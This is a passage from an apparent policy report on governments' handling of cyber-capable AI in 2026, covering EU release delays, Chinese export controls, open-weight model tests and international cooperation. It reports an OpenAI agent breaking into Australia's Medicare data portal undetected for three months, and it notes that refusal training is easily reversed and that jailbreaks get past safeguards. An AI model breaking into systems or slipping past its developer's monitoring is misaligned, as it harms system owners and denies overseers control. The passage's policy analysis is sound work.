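GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The regulation was mostly data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Features that handle images, audio and live video had more problems than text features. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties on developers applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

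Regulation therefore seems to explain most of the gap with the United States. It less obviously explains the difference between the EU and Britain, whose data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes that difference to the EU's stricter enforcement and its slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If GovAI is right, a government can reduce delays a good deal by explaining its rules early, without weakening them.

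The attributions can be no more accurate than the public record. A company that postpones a launch because the product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator, and an outside researcher would struggle to tell the difference. The percentages also weight minor releases and flagship models equally.

Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of AI capability, which is the most useful finding for cyber defence. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though its software developers could use the model through an API from the first day. Delays also became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either place.

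These figures support Smith's complaint about slow British access for the eight years as a whole, but not for 2026. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, draws the more moderate lesson that governments should weigh possible delays when they design AI rules.

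### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher action on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

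The three-month silence is more worrying than the damage, because if the agent had left a working password behind, someone else could have used it all winter. Requiring the portal's operator to report incidents would have achieved little while the operator did not know what had happened. Requiring the company running the agent to report them would have helped more, if it was monitoring its agents closely enough to notice.

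Australia has a reasonable chance of enforcing a duty to report break-ins on a company in San Francisco, because reporting one would hurt the developer much less than losing its Australian customers. Developers would resist much more strongly if Australia demanded to inspect an unreleased model, as they would if Britain did.

### Three ways to manage dependence

Other governments have mostly responded to dependence by investing, and cyber defence is only one of their reasons. Of the national programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski compare, the most expensive is that of the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight models, Falcon, and an agreement with the United States for a very large data-centre campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The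 investment has brought the country closer to the United States, which still controls the supply of chips.

India has concentrated on applying AI. It supports models such as Sarvam, which is trained on Indian languages for services including health and education, and it has a supercomputer with Emirati funding and American chips. Those services could keep running if the United States cut off access to American models. But Sarvam was not designed to find flaws in critical software, so it would not replace a model like Mythos 5 for Indian defenders.

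Japan comes closest to planning for a cut-off. It is investing in selected domestic models and computing as a fallback while staying part of global supply chains. This is sensible for a rich country that can't match the leaders, but the fallback's value depends on how well it performs when the main system is unavailable. A government could test this by switching its defenders to the domestic model for a day.

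### How China treats its own cyber-capable models

China is the other country that can restrict frontier models at the source. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The banned exports would include AI that generates malicious code and AI agents that serve key infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft would restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities, so companies could still export them if they followed the rules.

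China's draft cites the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems, much as American officials did in June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the proposals cover restricted technology that a company deploys overseas, but not access to a model on the company's own servers. The American order did cover that access. China's choice is easier to defend on security grounds, because a developer can monitor how customers use its servers and ban dangerous users.

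Chinese authorities have also been proud of the country's open-weight models. Beijing's city government publicised Kimi K3 under the headline *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The weights of GLM-5.3, another cyber-capable Chinese model, were becoming public around the time the ministries published their draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

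These two policies will be hard to separate. A general model that writes good code can usually find vulnerabilities too. If the ministries treat such a model as a restricted tool, they could slow or stop the open releases that other countries rely on. If they apply the controls only to specialised hacking products, models like Kimi K3 will remain available to everyone, including people who attack Chinese systems. Woodward and Rogoyski had warned that Beijing might reconsider open releases if somebody used the models against China. Countries that treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington should probably download them while they can.

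### Why open-weight models weaken both approaches

Nearly every measure described so far relies on a developer that still controls its model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't ban users, add a filter or withdraw it, so a government gains little by asking the developer to act or by threatening to fine it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that training a model to refuse requests is often easy to reverse.

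Governments can still test such a model before its weights are public, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that AISI had also used on Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, according to CAISI (2026). It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models had finished it in six or seven out of ten.

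With so few attempts, the average step is again the better measure. The testers also gave each model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was a model running its own commands on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the leading American models did it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was written a month before the test, and these results weaken its claim. In July, holding back the best closed models still kept substantial abilities away from attackers. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do, while Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For an attacker who could not jailbreak an American model, the practical difference between the models was therefore smaller than the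 scores suggest.

The test gave both governments an early warning but no power to stop the model's release. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the governments published their findings on 23 July and that Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence. Criminal gangs will ignore such a licence, though it may restrain companies that fear a lawsuit.

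### Removing the dangerous material before release

Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the text and exercises it used to train the model, but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a better safeguard for an open-weight model than training it to refuse, because users can't simply unlock knowledge that the model never acquired.

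The cuts had a limited effect. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since July. Most of the rest apparently came from better general programming, which Moonshot could hardly remove without making the model hard to sell.

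The figures also show the limits of one company's restraint. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival Chinese open-weight model, scored 85.7%. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro slightly too weak can download DeepSeek's model instead. A rule for all developers, like the British committee's proposal for stronger safeguards before publication, would be more useful if China adopted it.

### How long defenders have

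Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber capability. AISI's earlier estimate was four to seven months. The two groups used different tests and models, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the gap has widened. Counting from April, Epoch's estimate implies that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's cyber capability in about October or November 2026.

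Even a model behind the frontier can do serious damage when software makers are slow to release security fixes or users are slow to install them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and required only one click from the victim. Developing an attack from a published fix takes much less skill than discovering a flaw without one.

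Restricting open-weight models would also hurt the countries with the fewest alternatives. Hugging Face's defenders turned to an open-weight model in July when commercial models blocked their requests, and a government that loses access to American services may need one for everything. When Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models that month, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need tools comparable to attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. All of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. The coalition has the better argument for models that are already public, since a ban would mainly affect people who obey the law. Its argument is weaker for unreleased models, because withholding them could still give defenders time.

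### What governments have done together

The joint test of Kimi K3 is one of the more practical examples of cooperation so far. Two governments agreed on a method and published the same findings within a week of the model's launch, so other countries did not have to judge Moonshot's claims alone. Uren reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries, which include Australia and Canada, had jointly warned in June that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". The warning may have helped security chiefs argue for bigger budgets, but it gave none of the five governments more influence over a developer.

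By mid-October the United States and China, the two countries that do have that influence, had made progress on a system for notifying each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Such a system could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but a purely bilateral one would not have helped Australia in June.

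Britain hopes to bring more countries in when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Narayan said in October that AI would be a central focus of the presidency and that AISI would take a significant role in shaping a common understanding of technical standards. The G20 is a good place to try because its members include the United States and China as well as Australia, India and Japan. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree, which makes the task difficult.

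Incident notification is probably the most realistic goal, since the US and Chinese governments are already discussing it and including other countries would require little more of them. An agreement to test the most capable open-weight models before publication would reduce the danger more. It would need China's support above all, and the Chinese government would have to accept that a foreign test might delay a Chinese company's release.
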